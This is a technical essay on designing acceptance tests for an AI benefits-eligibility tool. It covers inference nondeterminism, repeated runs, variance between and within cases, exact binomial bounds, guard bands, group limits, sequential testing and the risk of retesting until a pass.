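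*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation in a model's answers to the other requests that the server processes in the same batch. It rejects the popular explanation that the variation comes from the chip's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives identical results every time, and the usual computation that produces a model's output has no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers, but a single customer can't control the rest of the batch, so the answers that customer receives vary unpredictably.

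In its main experiment, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

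Longer responses have more chances to differ between runs, but differently worded responses can both be correct, so testers need to know how often the final answer changes. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text of 790 responses but the final answer in only 33, or 2.5% of the problems. With Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text of 484 responses and the final answer in 16. Accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points for each model, because the number of answers that became correct nearly matched the number that became wrong.

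*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips, as well as batch size, change the output at temperature zero, so two teams with different equipment can get different results. The effect is largest for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. An early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows.

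### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up the fastest way of dividing the work. Thinking Machines Lab tested the speed of a smaller model and needed 26 seconds for 1,000 answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving one kernel. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of the eleven required deterministic output, all of them slowed down and the total fell to about 415.

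Later systems reduce the slowdown in different ways. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in groups of fixed size, and goes back to the last match if the two versions differ. It checks only requests that need identical output. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Their own system processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, so the ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more text than the batch-invariant approach. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported the smallest slowdown of these systems. They kept most of the fast kernels and fixed the few settings that depend on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the serving programs' own deterministic modes.

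A mode labelled deterministic may still allow some variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two versions each of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. They compared logits bit by bit while changing the batch, the way the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier computation. Three of the four versions gave perfect matches on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Gemma3-4B all four had mismatches under every kind of change. Neither vLLM version matched in any of 90 comparisons when the prompt was split differently. Many such mismatches would never change a word of the output, and Qin and colleagues don't regard them as necessarily bugs. Their own system, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes.

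None of this ensures that two teams with different equipment will get the same results. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to other chips, kernel versions or number formats, and Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only for one model on one installation with one set of fixed values.

For a test of 400 files, even a tenfold slowdown would be acceptable. But the benefits company rents its model, so it can use a deterministic mode only if the host offers one. It would also have to keep running the product in that mode after the test, or caseworkers would not get the perfect repeatability that the test showed.

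### Four demands a plan can make

Since identical output is expensive and sometimes unavailable, the test plan should state what kind of agreement it requires.

| Demand | What two runs must agree on | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Every character, or every bit of every logit | Replaying a disputed decision, or checking that a software change had no effect |
| Same decision | The label or action for each case, whatever the wording | Systems that decide about individuals |
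| Same score within a margin | The average over all cases | Drafting and summarising tools, and comparisons between models |
| Same verdict | Pass or fail | Certification, purchasing and inspection |

If two runs use the same files and pass rule and produce identical output, they reach the same decision on every case. Their scores and verdicts will also match if the grader is consistent and scores only the decision. If the scores are only within a margin of each other, the verdicts can still differ, because the pass mark may lie between the two scores. Close scores can also come from different outputs. On the mathematics problems, Qwen's score stayed within 0.3 points while 60% of its texts changed.

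Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random seed, on the same model and installation, always produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both outputs reach. One output may stop earlier than the other. A system that made the same mistake every time would still meet this definition.

For the benefits tool, it is reasonable to require the same decision on every run. An applicant is unaffected if her refusal letter says "over" instead of "above", but she could fairly complain if her eligibility depended on how busy a data centre was. Perfect agreement is unrealistic on a rented model, so the plan could allow at most 1% of labels to change between two runs. The tool would fail this test because 3.25% of its labels changed.

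The margin for a score can be calculated from the repeat test. Thirteen labels changed, and each change moved the count of correct answers by one. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 answers. Two runs under the same conditions should therefore differ by no more than about 7 answers, or 1.8 percentage points, 95% of the time. The second morning's score of 369 is well within that margin of 372. The audit office's score of 351 is 21 answers away, which chance variation between runs can hardly explain. The auditors were therefore right to look for a changed condition, which turned out to be the scanner setting.

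Getting the same verdict on every run is hard when a tool's score is close to the pass mark. If the plan requires a lower 95% confidence bound of at least 90%, 369 correct answers pass and 368 fail. Suppose the tool would average 370.5 correct answers over many runs, halfway between its first two results. A single run has a standard deviation of about 2.5 answers, so roughly one run in five would fail even with the same files, testers and tool. A regulator who wants stable verdicts needs either a tool that clears the mark comfortably or a test whose results vary less.

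### More cases or more runs

Two things make a measured accuracy uncertain. The testers happened to draw these cases and not others, and the tool happened to answer them as it did on that day. To separate the two, let pᵢ be the chance that the tool gets case i right. The score on run j of that case is then

sᵢⱼ = pᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where eᵢⱼ is the chance deviation on that run and averages zero. With n cases and k runs of each, the measured accuracy is

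(1/n) Σ pᵢ + (1/nk) ΣΣ eᵢⱼ.

The first term is an average of n independent draws, so its variance is the between-case variance σ_b², the variance of pᵢ, divided by n. The second is an average of nk independent deviations, so its variance is the within-case variance σ_w² divided by nk. The deviations average zero whichever cases the testers draw, so the two terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

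variance of the measured accuracy = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

For right-or-wrong scores, σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all cases, and σ_b² + σ_w² equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. For example, if σ_b² is 0.06 and σ_w² is 0.03, they add up to 0.09, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

| Test | σ_b²/n | σ_w²/(nk) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, one run each | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 1.7 points |
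| 300 cases, five runs each | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 1.5 points |
| 600 cases, one run each | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 1.2 points |

Running each of 300 cases five times takes 1,500 runs but reduces the standard error less than running 600 cases once each. Even with unlimited runs per case, a test with 300 cases would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that testers with a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many cases as possible and repeat cases only when they have no new ones.

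That advice assumes that a case costs nothing apart from its runs. For the benefits tool, two experienced caseworkers have to decide every file, and a run costs a few cents. If a case costs c₁ to prepare and a run costs c₂, the formula above gives the most precise result for a given budget when

k = √(c₁σ_w² / (c₂σ_b²)).

If caseworkers' time costs 30 euros per case and each run costs 10 cents, the variances above give a k of about 12. A budget of 9,030 euros pays for 300 cases with one run each, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points, or 289 cases with twelve runs each, which gives 1.5 points. Repeated runs are therefore worth paying for here, though the gain is modest.

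Repeated runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. Mustahsan and colleagues give a second formula, √(p(1 − p)/(nk)), which treats every run as a new case. For 300 cases with five runs each, it gives 0.8 points, about half the correct figure, and it is valid only if every case is equally hard. The safe method is to average the k runs of each case first, then divide the standard deviation of those n averages by √n. This includes both sources of uncertainty without separating them. The cases must still be independent, and so must the runs, so testers have to switch off any feature that reuses stored answers.

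Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the within-case variance, σ_w². The chance that a case is right on one run and wrong on the other is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so σ_w² is about half the share of cases whose result changed. For the 400 applications, that is half of 13/400, or 0.016. The average accuracy over the two runs was 92.6%, which gives a total variance of 0.068 and leaves 0.052 between cases. Unlimited reruns of the same applications would lower the standard error only from 1.3 percentage points for a single run to 1.1.

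When testers compare two systems on the same cases, most of the between-case variation drops out of the difference, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. The remaining variation comes largely from differences between runs. Wang found this pattern in most comparisons between language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy would need a lead of about 11 percentage points to be clearly better if the testers ran each problem once and ignored the fact that both models had answered the same problems. If they compared the models problem by problem and averaged over many runs, 2 to 4 points would typically be enough. To find out whether a new prompt improves the tool, the company should run the old and new prompts on the same files, several times each.

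### Two tools with 90% accuracy

Suppose one tool always gets the same 90% of cases right and always fails on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of getting each case right on any run. Both score 90% on average, so testers cannot distinguish them from a single run. Over five runs, the first tool gets 90% of cases right every time, whereas the second does so for only 59% (0.9⁵). If testers count a case as solved when at least one of the five runs succeeds, the second tool scores 99.999%.

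The difference affects what a deployer can do about the errors. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that deployers can target remedies at failures on a fixed and identifiable group of tasks, but not at unpredictable failures. If the benefits tool always failed on self-employed applicants, the office could send those files to a caseworker. The point is less convincing when a task is safe to repeat. Running the second tool five times on each file and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to 99.1%, though it wouldn't help the first tool. But an agent that issues refunds or deletes records can't make five attempts and keep the most common result.

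Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in such agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had survived a check for errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if it allowed that setting. The measure of outcome consistency was

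C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and one that it solves half the time counts as close to 0.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each attempt but took them in a different order. The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

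Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The measure may also explain part of the result, since an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets the highest consistency score. Using only five attempts also slightly overstates consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a true C of 0.64, but would average 0.71 when measured this way. The study used two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so the results may not apply to other agents. The 2026 conference version is the one to cite, because an earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency.

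*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from far more runs. Its 60,000 attempts covered three models, two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings. The share of tasks solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by up to 24.9 percentage points. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Many published improvements fall within this variation.

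Mustahsan and colleagues measure consistency with the intraclass correlation, σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), the share of total variance that comes from differences between cases. With 64 runs per question, GPT-4o with web search reached 0.30 on GAIA's hardest level, where it was right 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 reached 0.63 and was right 44.2% of the time. The benefits tool's two runs give about 0.76. A low value can also mean that the cases are about equally hard, so the report should include the within-case variance as well.

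### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

How much of this uncertainty belongs in the reported interval depends on what the testers want to estimate. NIST AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the test's own questions, which it calls benchmark accuracy, from generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term of the variance formula, σ_w²/(nk), counts. In the example with 300 cases and one run each, the standard error is 1.0 point for benchmark accuracy and 1.7 points for generalized accuracy. Five runs per case would lower the first to 0.4 points but the second only to 1.5.

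The benefits company needs generalized accuracy to support its claim about future applicants. An auditor checking whether the host has changed the model needs benchmark accuracy instead, because the twenty check files aren't meant to represent any others. Two models can differ clearly on one measure and not on the other, as happened with some of the 22 leading language models that NIST tested on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report* explains that the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

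NIST also tried a method common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that model m answers question i correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + bᵢ,

where aₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. The method treats the values of bᵢ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they spread. Because the data from all 22 models help to establish which questions are hard, the intervals for generalized accuracy come out narrower than with simple averages.

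To get an accuracy figure from such a model, testers have to average p over all questions. If ability is 3 and the values of bᵢ have a standard deviation of 2, a question of average difficulty has a 95% chance of being answered correctly, but the average over all questions is only 87%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

The variance estimates showed different patterns on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks where the language models averaged about 83%. One task has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models' results on each question were fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic task, questions differed less from each other, and results on the same question varied more. The difficulty estimates also showed that GPQA's chemistry questions were especially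 hard for these models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the questions' difficulty for the models.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, although NIST notes that testers can check some of them against the data. For the benefits tool, the assumption that needs the most care is that the difficulty of the files follows a normal distribution. If the tool handles most files perfectly and almost always fails on a few unusual ones, the difficulties form two clusters, and a bell curve would describe them poorly. A company testing one tool on 400 files also has no results from other models to draw on. For such a company, the simple method of averaging the runs of each case first is probably good enough.

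### Retrained models that disagree about individuals

Everything so far concerns one trained model. Retraining it can change the labels of many individuals even if the accuracy stays the same. This effect, called predictive multiplicity, is possible because two models can make the same number of errors on different people. On a yes-or-no question, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Two versions that each make 28 errors in 400 files could therefore disagree on as many as 56 files, if all their errors were on different files.

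Frohnapfel and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is. One of their datasets was COMPAS, a much-studied set of US records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For about 48% of the people in it, at least one of 500 decision trees trained in varied ways disagreed with the others. A program that listed every sufficiently accurate tree, more than two million of them, found disagreement on 52%, so a few hundred models were enough to find most of it.

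These percentages overstate the problem for most people, because they include anyone for whom even one of the 500 models gives a different prediction. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also report the share of people for whom the models are almost evenly split, with more than 40% in the minority. Their main experiments also used a loose definition of similar accuracy, which included any model within 10 percentage points of the best one. On a task of predicting who has a job, the best model was 77.6% accurate, so a model at 67.6% still qualified. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from less accurate models.

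Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act gives this legal weight, because it requires providers to give accuracy figures for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", which a provider could reasonably read as requiring figures by group. The researchers advise deployers to check each person's conflict ratio and involve a human when it is high, but acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act now requires.

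Deterministic serving does not reduce this kind of variation. An applicant would get the same label every morning, but that label could still depend on chance in training. The benefits company will see similar variation whenever its supplier releases a new version of the model. Even if the old and new versions both get 93% of the files right, the testers should count how many labels changed and have a caseworker read those files.

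## Setting the acceptance range

Results vary even when nothing has changed, so the pass rule needs two numbers: a limit on the tool's true error rate, for example 2% wrongful refusals among eligible applicants, and an acceptance range for the measured rate. The acceptance range has to be stricter than the limit, because a tool with a true rate of 3% can score under 2% by chance. Choosing the limit is a policy decision, and once it is made, the testers can calculate the acceptance range.

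### Where the limit comes from

The office could set the limit at caseworkers' current error rate. It would have to measure this rate, because its register doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Suppose a panel reviews 340 eligible applicants from last year and finds that caseworkers wrongly refused 10 of them, or 2.9%. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 5.3%, so "as good as a caseworker" is still too vague to be a limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that a tool may do better than people on one metric and worse on another.

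The procedure that the tool replaces may do better than a single caseworker, since it can include reminders about missing papers and a second signature on refusals. The right target for the tool may be lower or higher than that procedure's performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that a system that only sorts cases for human attention could perform worse than the existing procedure. They also note the argument that an AI system should be held to a higher standard than the procedure it replaces because people may find its decisions harder to contest.

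The state of the art is another possible basis for the range. CEN-CENELEC define it as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, meaning generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. It shows what is achievable, which may be better or worse than what is tolerable. If every eligibility tool on the market wrongly refused 6% of eligible people, that would not make 6% acceptable. A limit of 2% would be hard to defend if good tools commonly achieved 0.5%.

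The city can also start from a tolerable number of harms and work backwards. Suppose it decides that at most 20 eligible families a year may lose the allowance through a wrongful refusal that nobody corrects. It has 5,000 eligible applicants a year, and caseworkers and appeals together correct 80% of the tool's wrongful refusals. The limit is then

20 / (5,000 × 0.2) = 2%.

This is the only one of the four methods that starts from what happens to applicants, so it should normally set the limit, with the other three as checks. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that caseworkers correct 80% of the tool's wrongful refusals. If they came to trust the tool and corrected only 60%, the limit would have to fall to 1%.

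The limit can also apply to the tool and its human reviewers together. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, with a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a clinician. Alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a combined target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. The researchers chose the review rule on one set of cases, froze it, and then checked it on another.

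European standards will not set the number, because CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft lets providers decide which levels are acceptable. The draft has separate subclauses on the criteria for individual risks that remain after safety measures and for the overall risk, and an annex on evidence for those criteria. A provider that follows it should be able to explain why it chose 2%, but another provider could follow the same draft and choose 5%.

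### Should the law fix the number?

Many laws set numerical limits. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), uses examples such as a speed limit of 100 km/h and a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre for a steroid in animals. Everyone knows such a limit in advance, an inspector can enforce it without first debating what is appropriate, and a company cannot choose a more lenient one. A fixed limit on wrongful refusals would give applicants the same protection in every city.

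Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" under the AI Act, because its high-risk uses are too varied and the right level depends on value judgements about each one. Also, unlike a car's speed, which is the same whoever measures it, an error rate depends on the test files. A provider could meet a legal limit of 2% by testing on clean scans from salaried tenants. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify the sampling, the answer key and the metric as well as the limit, and update all of them as systems improved.

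These objections are strong against a single threshold for all high-risk systems but weaker against a threshold for one use. American law already attaches financial penalties to a 6% payment error rate in food aid, although that example also shows how much depends on which errors the metric counts. Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards specify the process and the evidence, while sector-specific profiles set thresholds and acceptance criteria. For the benefits tool, a housing ministry could publish a profile that sets a sampling method and a limit on wrongful refusals. Until it does, the city can write both into its contract.

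### Why the measured rate is not enough

If the testers pass any tool with a measured error rate of 2% or less, a test on 523 eligible applicants allows up to 10 errors. A tool with a true error rate just above 2% would pass a little over half the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in twelve.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found the same weakness in systems that answer only when their stated confidence is high enough. For each language, the researchers picked the lowest confidence threshold that kept the measured error rate at or below 5%. On new data, the error rate exceeded 5% in about half the combinations of language and data split.

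Measurement science distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. OIML notes that without a guard band, the chance of a wrong verdict on a result very close to the limit can reach 50%. A guard band of two standard uncertainties, the usual default for proving conformity, keeps the chance that an accepted item is out of tolerance to at most 2.3% if the uncertainty is normally distributed.

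Requiring the upper confidence bound to be below the limit creates a guard band automatically. In the normal approximation, the upper 95% bound is the measured rate plus 1.645 standard errors, so the two conditions

measured rate + 1.645 × standard error ≤ limit

measured rate ≤ limit − 1.645 × standard error

are the same rule. More cases reduce the standard error and so narrow the guard band.

The burden of proof determines which side of the limit the guard band belongs on. The company claims that its tool meets the limit, so uncertainty should count against the company. Police who issue a speeding ticket have to prove that the driver exceeded the limit. OIML calculates that if the radar's standard uncertainty is 2%, police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% confident that a driver exceeded a 100 km/h limit. An authority that wanted to take the benefits tool off the market would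 likewise have to prove that the tool fails to meet its limit.

In a test on 523 eligible applicants, 5 or fewer errors would support the company's claim with 95% confidence, according to the exact calculations in the next subsection. An authority could show a breach with the same confidence if there were 17 or more errors. A result of 6 to 16 errors is inconclusive about whether the tool meets the limit. The plan should specify how to treat such a result. If the tool is not yet on the market, the sensible choice is not to pass the tool.

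### Exact bounds for the 2% claim

With so few errors the normal approximation is unreliable, so the testers should use the binomial distribution directly. If the true rate is p, the chance of at most c errors in n independent cases is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The exact upper 95% bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is exact in the sense that its lowest chance of covering the true rate equals the stated level, as Scholz (2007) explains. For many true rates the coverage is somewhat higher than 95%, so the bound is cautious.

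With no errors, this is the calculation used earlier for the 26 minority-language applicants. To bring the bound down to a limit L, the testers need

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − L),

which for 2% gives the same 149 cases as before. For a limit of one in a thousand, the figure is 2,995, which appears in both *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026). If the testers want to allow up to 5 errors and still support the 2% claim, they need 523 eligible applicants.

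The lenient version of the benefits tool wrongly refused 4 of 340 eligible applicants. Its measured rate of 1.2% is well under the limit, but the exact upper bound on that rate is 2.7%, which exceeds the limit, so this version fails. The rule allows at most 2 errors in 340 cases.

A test can also reject a good tool. OIML calls the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. All the rules below keep the consumer's risk at or below 5% for a tool with a true rate of 2% or more, but they differ greatly in the producer's risk.

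| Eligible cases | Errors allowed | Highest passing rate | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 0% | 22% | 47% |
| 340 | 2 | 0.6% | 34% | 76% |
| 523 | 5 | 1.0% | 58% | 95% |
| 969 | 12 | 1.2% | 82% | over 99% |
| 1,271 | 17 | 1.3% | 91% | over 99% |

A tool that makes half the permitted errors would fail the smallest test almost four times out of five. For this tool, 969 eligible applicants would be a reasonable minimum. Since 85% of applicants are eligible, the testers would need about 1,140 files. At 30 euros per file for caseworkers' time, this would cost about 34,000 euros.

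The required sample size depends on how far the true rate is from the limit, and the true rate is unknown before testing. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) calculated sample sizes for testing a medical triage system that had to find at least 91% of critical cases. For an 80% chance of passing, the test would need 145 critical cases if the system's true recall was 97%, 365 if it was 95% and 1,535 if it was 93%. (Bayizere used a slightly stricter bound, with 2.5% in each tail.) A small pilot on separate files can give the benefits company a rough idea of its own true rate before it pays for the main test.

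Small tests also make a pass less informative. Suppose half the tools that companies submit have a true rate of 1% and the other half have a rate just over the 2% limit. Of the tools that pass on 149 cases, 18% would be over the limit, compared with 8% on 523 cases. These shares differ from the 5% in the rule because that figure is the chance that a tool over the limit passes.

The 5% level is a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead derives a threshold from how bad each of the two wrong verdicts would be. If approving an unsafe system is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, approval makes sense only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. With the same even mix of tools, a pass on 523 cases lowers those odds to about 1 to 11.5, and a pass on 1,271 cases lowers them to about 1 to 18. If L were 20, neither would be enough,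 and the plan would need a stricter confidence level. For an L of 100, the paper calculates a minimum of 915 tests for a harm that occurs once in 100 cases, and 9,204 for one that occurs once in 1,000.

These figures hold only if the cases are independent and the answer key is correct. If the key wrongly records six ineligible applicants as eligible, a perfect tool would be marked wrong on six cases and fail the 523-case test.

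### Ranges with two ends

An error rate needs only an upper limit, but a measurement that can be too high or too low needs a lower limit as well. In OIML's example, a grocery scale with a one-kilogram weight on it must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams. The benefits tool reads monthly income from payslips. Reading it too high leads to wrongful refusals, and reading it too low leads to wrongful grants. The plan could require the tool's average reading error to be between −10 and +10 euros.

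Each end then needs its own guard band. If the standard error of the average is 2 euros, the acceptance range for the measured average is about −6.7 to +6.7 euros. If the standard error is 5 euros, a quarter of the width of the permitted range, only results between about −1 and +1 euros give 95% confidence that the true average is inside that range. Even a tool with no average error would then usually fail, so the testers need more payslips.

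The average error can also be near zero because large errors cancel out. A tool that reads half the payslips 500 euros too high and half 500 euros too low would pass, so the plan should also limit the share of readings that are wrong by more than, for example, 50 euros.

### Several criteria at once

The grant claim is meant to stop a tool from meeting the refusal limit by calling everyone eligible. Bayizere's first pass rule had no such safeguard and checked only recall on critical cases. One version of the triage system reached 97% recall by labelling nearly all the urgent cases as critical too. It recognised fewer than 1% of urgent cases as urgent, but it passed even though another version was better.

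*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that for any weighted average of two or more scores, one system can have the higher average and still be worse on a critical score. It recommends setting a separate maximum for each critical error, such as a wrong amount or a debit read as a credit. A system passes only if the upper confidence bound for each error is within that error's maximum.

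Requiring a tool to meet every limit makes passing harder for good tools. If a tool has a 90% chance of meeting each of five limits, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five (0.9⁵). To pass the whole test 90% of the time, it would need a 97.9% chance on each. The results are often related, since a badly scanned file can cause several kinds of error at once, and the chance of meeting all five is then higher than 59%. The plan should still state a good tool's chance of passing the whole test and keep the list of pass-or-fail limits short. Testers can report other metrics without setting limits for them.

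The testers may also have to raise the confidence level for each criterion, depending on what they want to claim. Five separate 95% bounds are enough for an overall pass or fail verdict, because a tool that breaks one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that criterion, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all five. But the company may want to print the five bounds in its manual and claim that all of them hold. Five independent 95% bounds all hold only about 77% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the five bounds, so that each becomes a 99% bound. The smallest test that can confirm the 2% limit with no errors then grows from 149 cases to 228.

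### Limits for groups

The city might want the 2% limit to hold for each group, not just overall. With ten groups, that would take at least 1,490 eligible applicants with no errors. A 5% limit would require 59 cases with no errors, or 93 with at most one, for each group. The testers drew 100 applicants with eviction notices, enough to allow one error, but the tool made six.

Even this looser rule is strict when there are many groups. A tool with a true rate of 1% in every group would pass in any one group of 100 cases 74% of the time, but in all ten groups only about 5% of the time.

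The opposite rule would fail a group only when the data prove a breach, which would protect small groups poorly. If the tool wrongly refused 2 of 26 applicants who use the minority language, the measured rate would be 7.7%, but the lower 95% bound would be 1.4%, so the test would not prove a breach of the 2% limit. The company could then truthfully report that no group had failed. A fairer plan allows three results for each group: shown to meet the limit, shown to break it, or too few cases to tell. For groups with too few cases, the manual should print the bound, and the office could have caseworkers decide these groups' applications without the tool until there are more data.

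### Stopping early

The exact bound assumes that testers fix the number of cases beforehand, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* points out. If they decide when to stop based on the results, for example once the answer looks clear, they need a different procedure.

Suppose the testers check the results after 149 eligible applicants and pass the tool if it has made no errors. If it has made some, they continue to 523 and pass it if the total is at most 5. Each rule alone gives a tool with a true error rate of 2% at most a 5% chance of passing, but together they give it nearly 9%. One remedy is to limit the chance to 2.5% at each check. The tool then passes early with no errors in 183 cases, or later with at most 5 in 581. Testers can stop early to fail a tool without this correction, because under the 523-case rule a sixth error means failure whenever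 it occurs.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that lets testers check the results after every case. They calculate the ratio of how likely the results are at a true error rate of 2% to how likely they are at 1%. Each error doubles this ratio, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 (about 0.99). Testers stop and pass the tool when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90, or stop and fail it when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.10. With these limits, a tool with a 2% error rate passes about 5% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate passes about 90% of the time.

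A tool with no errors therefore passes after 285 cases, and each error adds about 69 more. Four errors in the first 50 cases fail it. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would need about 760 cases on average, compared with 1,271 for a fixed test with similar risks. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many files the caseworkers will have to decide, and the plan needs a rule for tests that run long.

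### Testing until the tool passes

A company that fails can simply test again. If a bad tool has a 5% chance of passing each time, and each attempt uses a new sample, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If the company then shows the city only the successful report, the verdict can be worth very little even if every number in the report is correct.

Repeating the test on the same files can be even worse. Under the earlier rule for overall accuracy, a tool needed 369 correct answers out of 400, and the count varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A tool that averages 366 should fail, but it reaches 369 in about 16% of runs, so it has about an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

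A company may have an honest reason for a second attempt. It may have fixed a real fault, or its tool may be good but have failed by chance, which happens 42% of the time to a tool with a 1% error rate tested on 523 cases. The plan can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the permitted attempts. If the company may try ten times, each attempt gets 0.5%, and the smallest error-free sample rises from 149 to 263. The plan could instead give the first attempt 2.5% and halve the share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5% however often the company tries. Each attempt needs fresh files, because the developers have learned from the old ones.

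These rules work only if someone counts the attempts. The city can require the company to register each test beforehand and report them all, or it can have the audit office hold the files and run the test. The limit must also stay the same for every attempt. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a system does not qualify if none of its settings meets the constraints.

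### One run or a four-part bar

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much the acceptance rule matters. The experiment covered six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund, reconciling a balance with a list of transactions and classifying a client under EU rules. Ahuja tested four models on each kind of work in three configurations, and ran each of the 72 combinations three times at temperature zero. In the plain configuration, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, and in the third it had to check its own work as well.

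Ahuja then judged every combination by two bars. The demonstration bar required one fully correct run on one case, which is roughly what a manager sees in a sales meeting. The production bar had four criteria. Of the 72 combinations, 57 cleared the demonstration bar and 32 the production bar. The 25 that cleared only the first failed for these reasons, often more than one at a time:

| Criterion | Requirement | Failed it | Failed only this |
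|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% of elements correct over all cases and runs | 22 | 2 |
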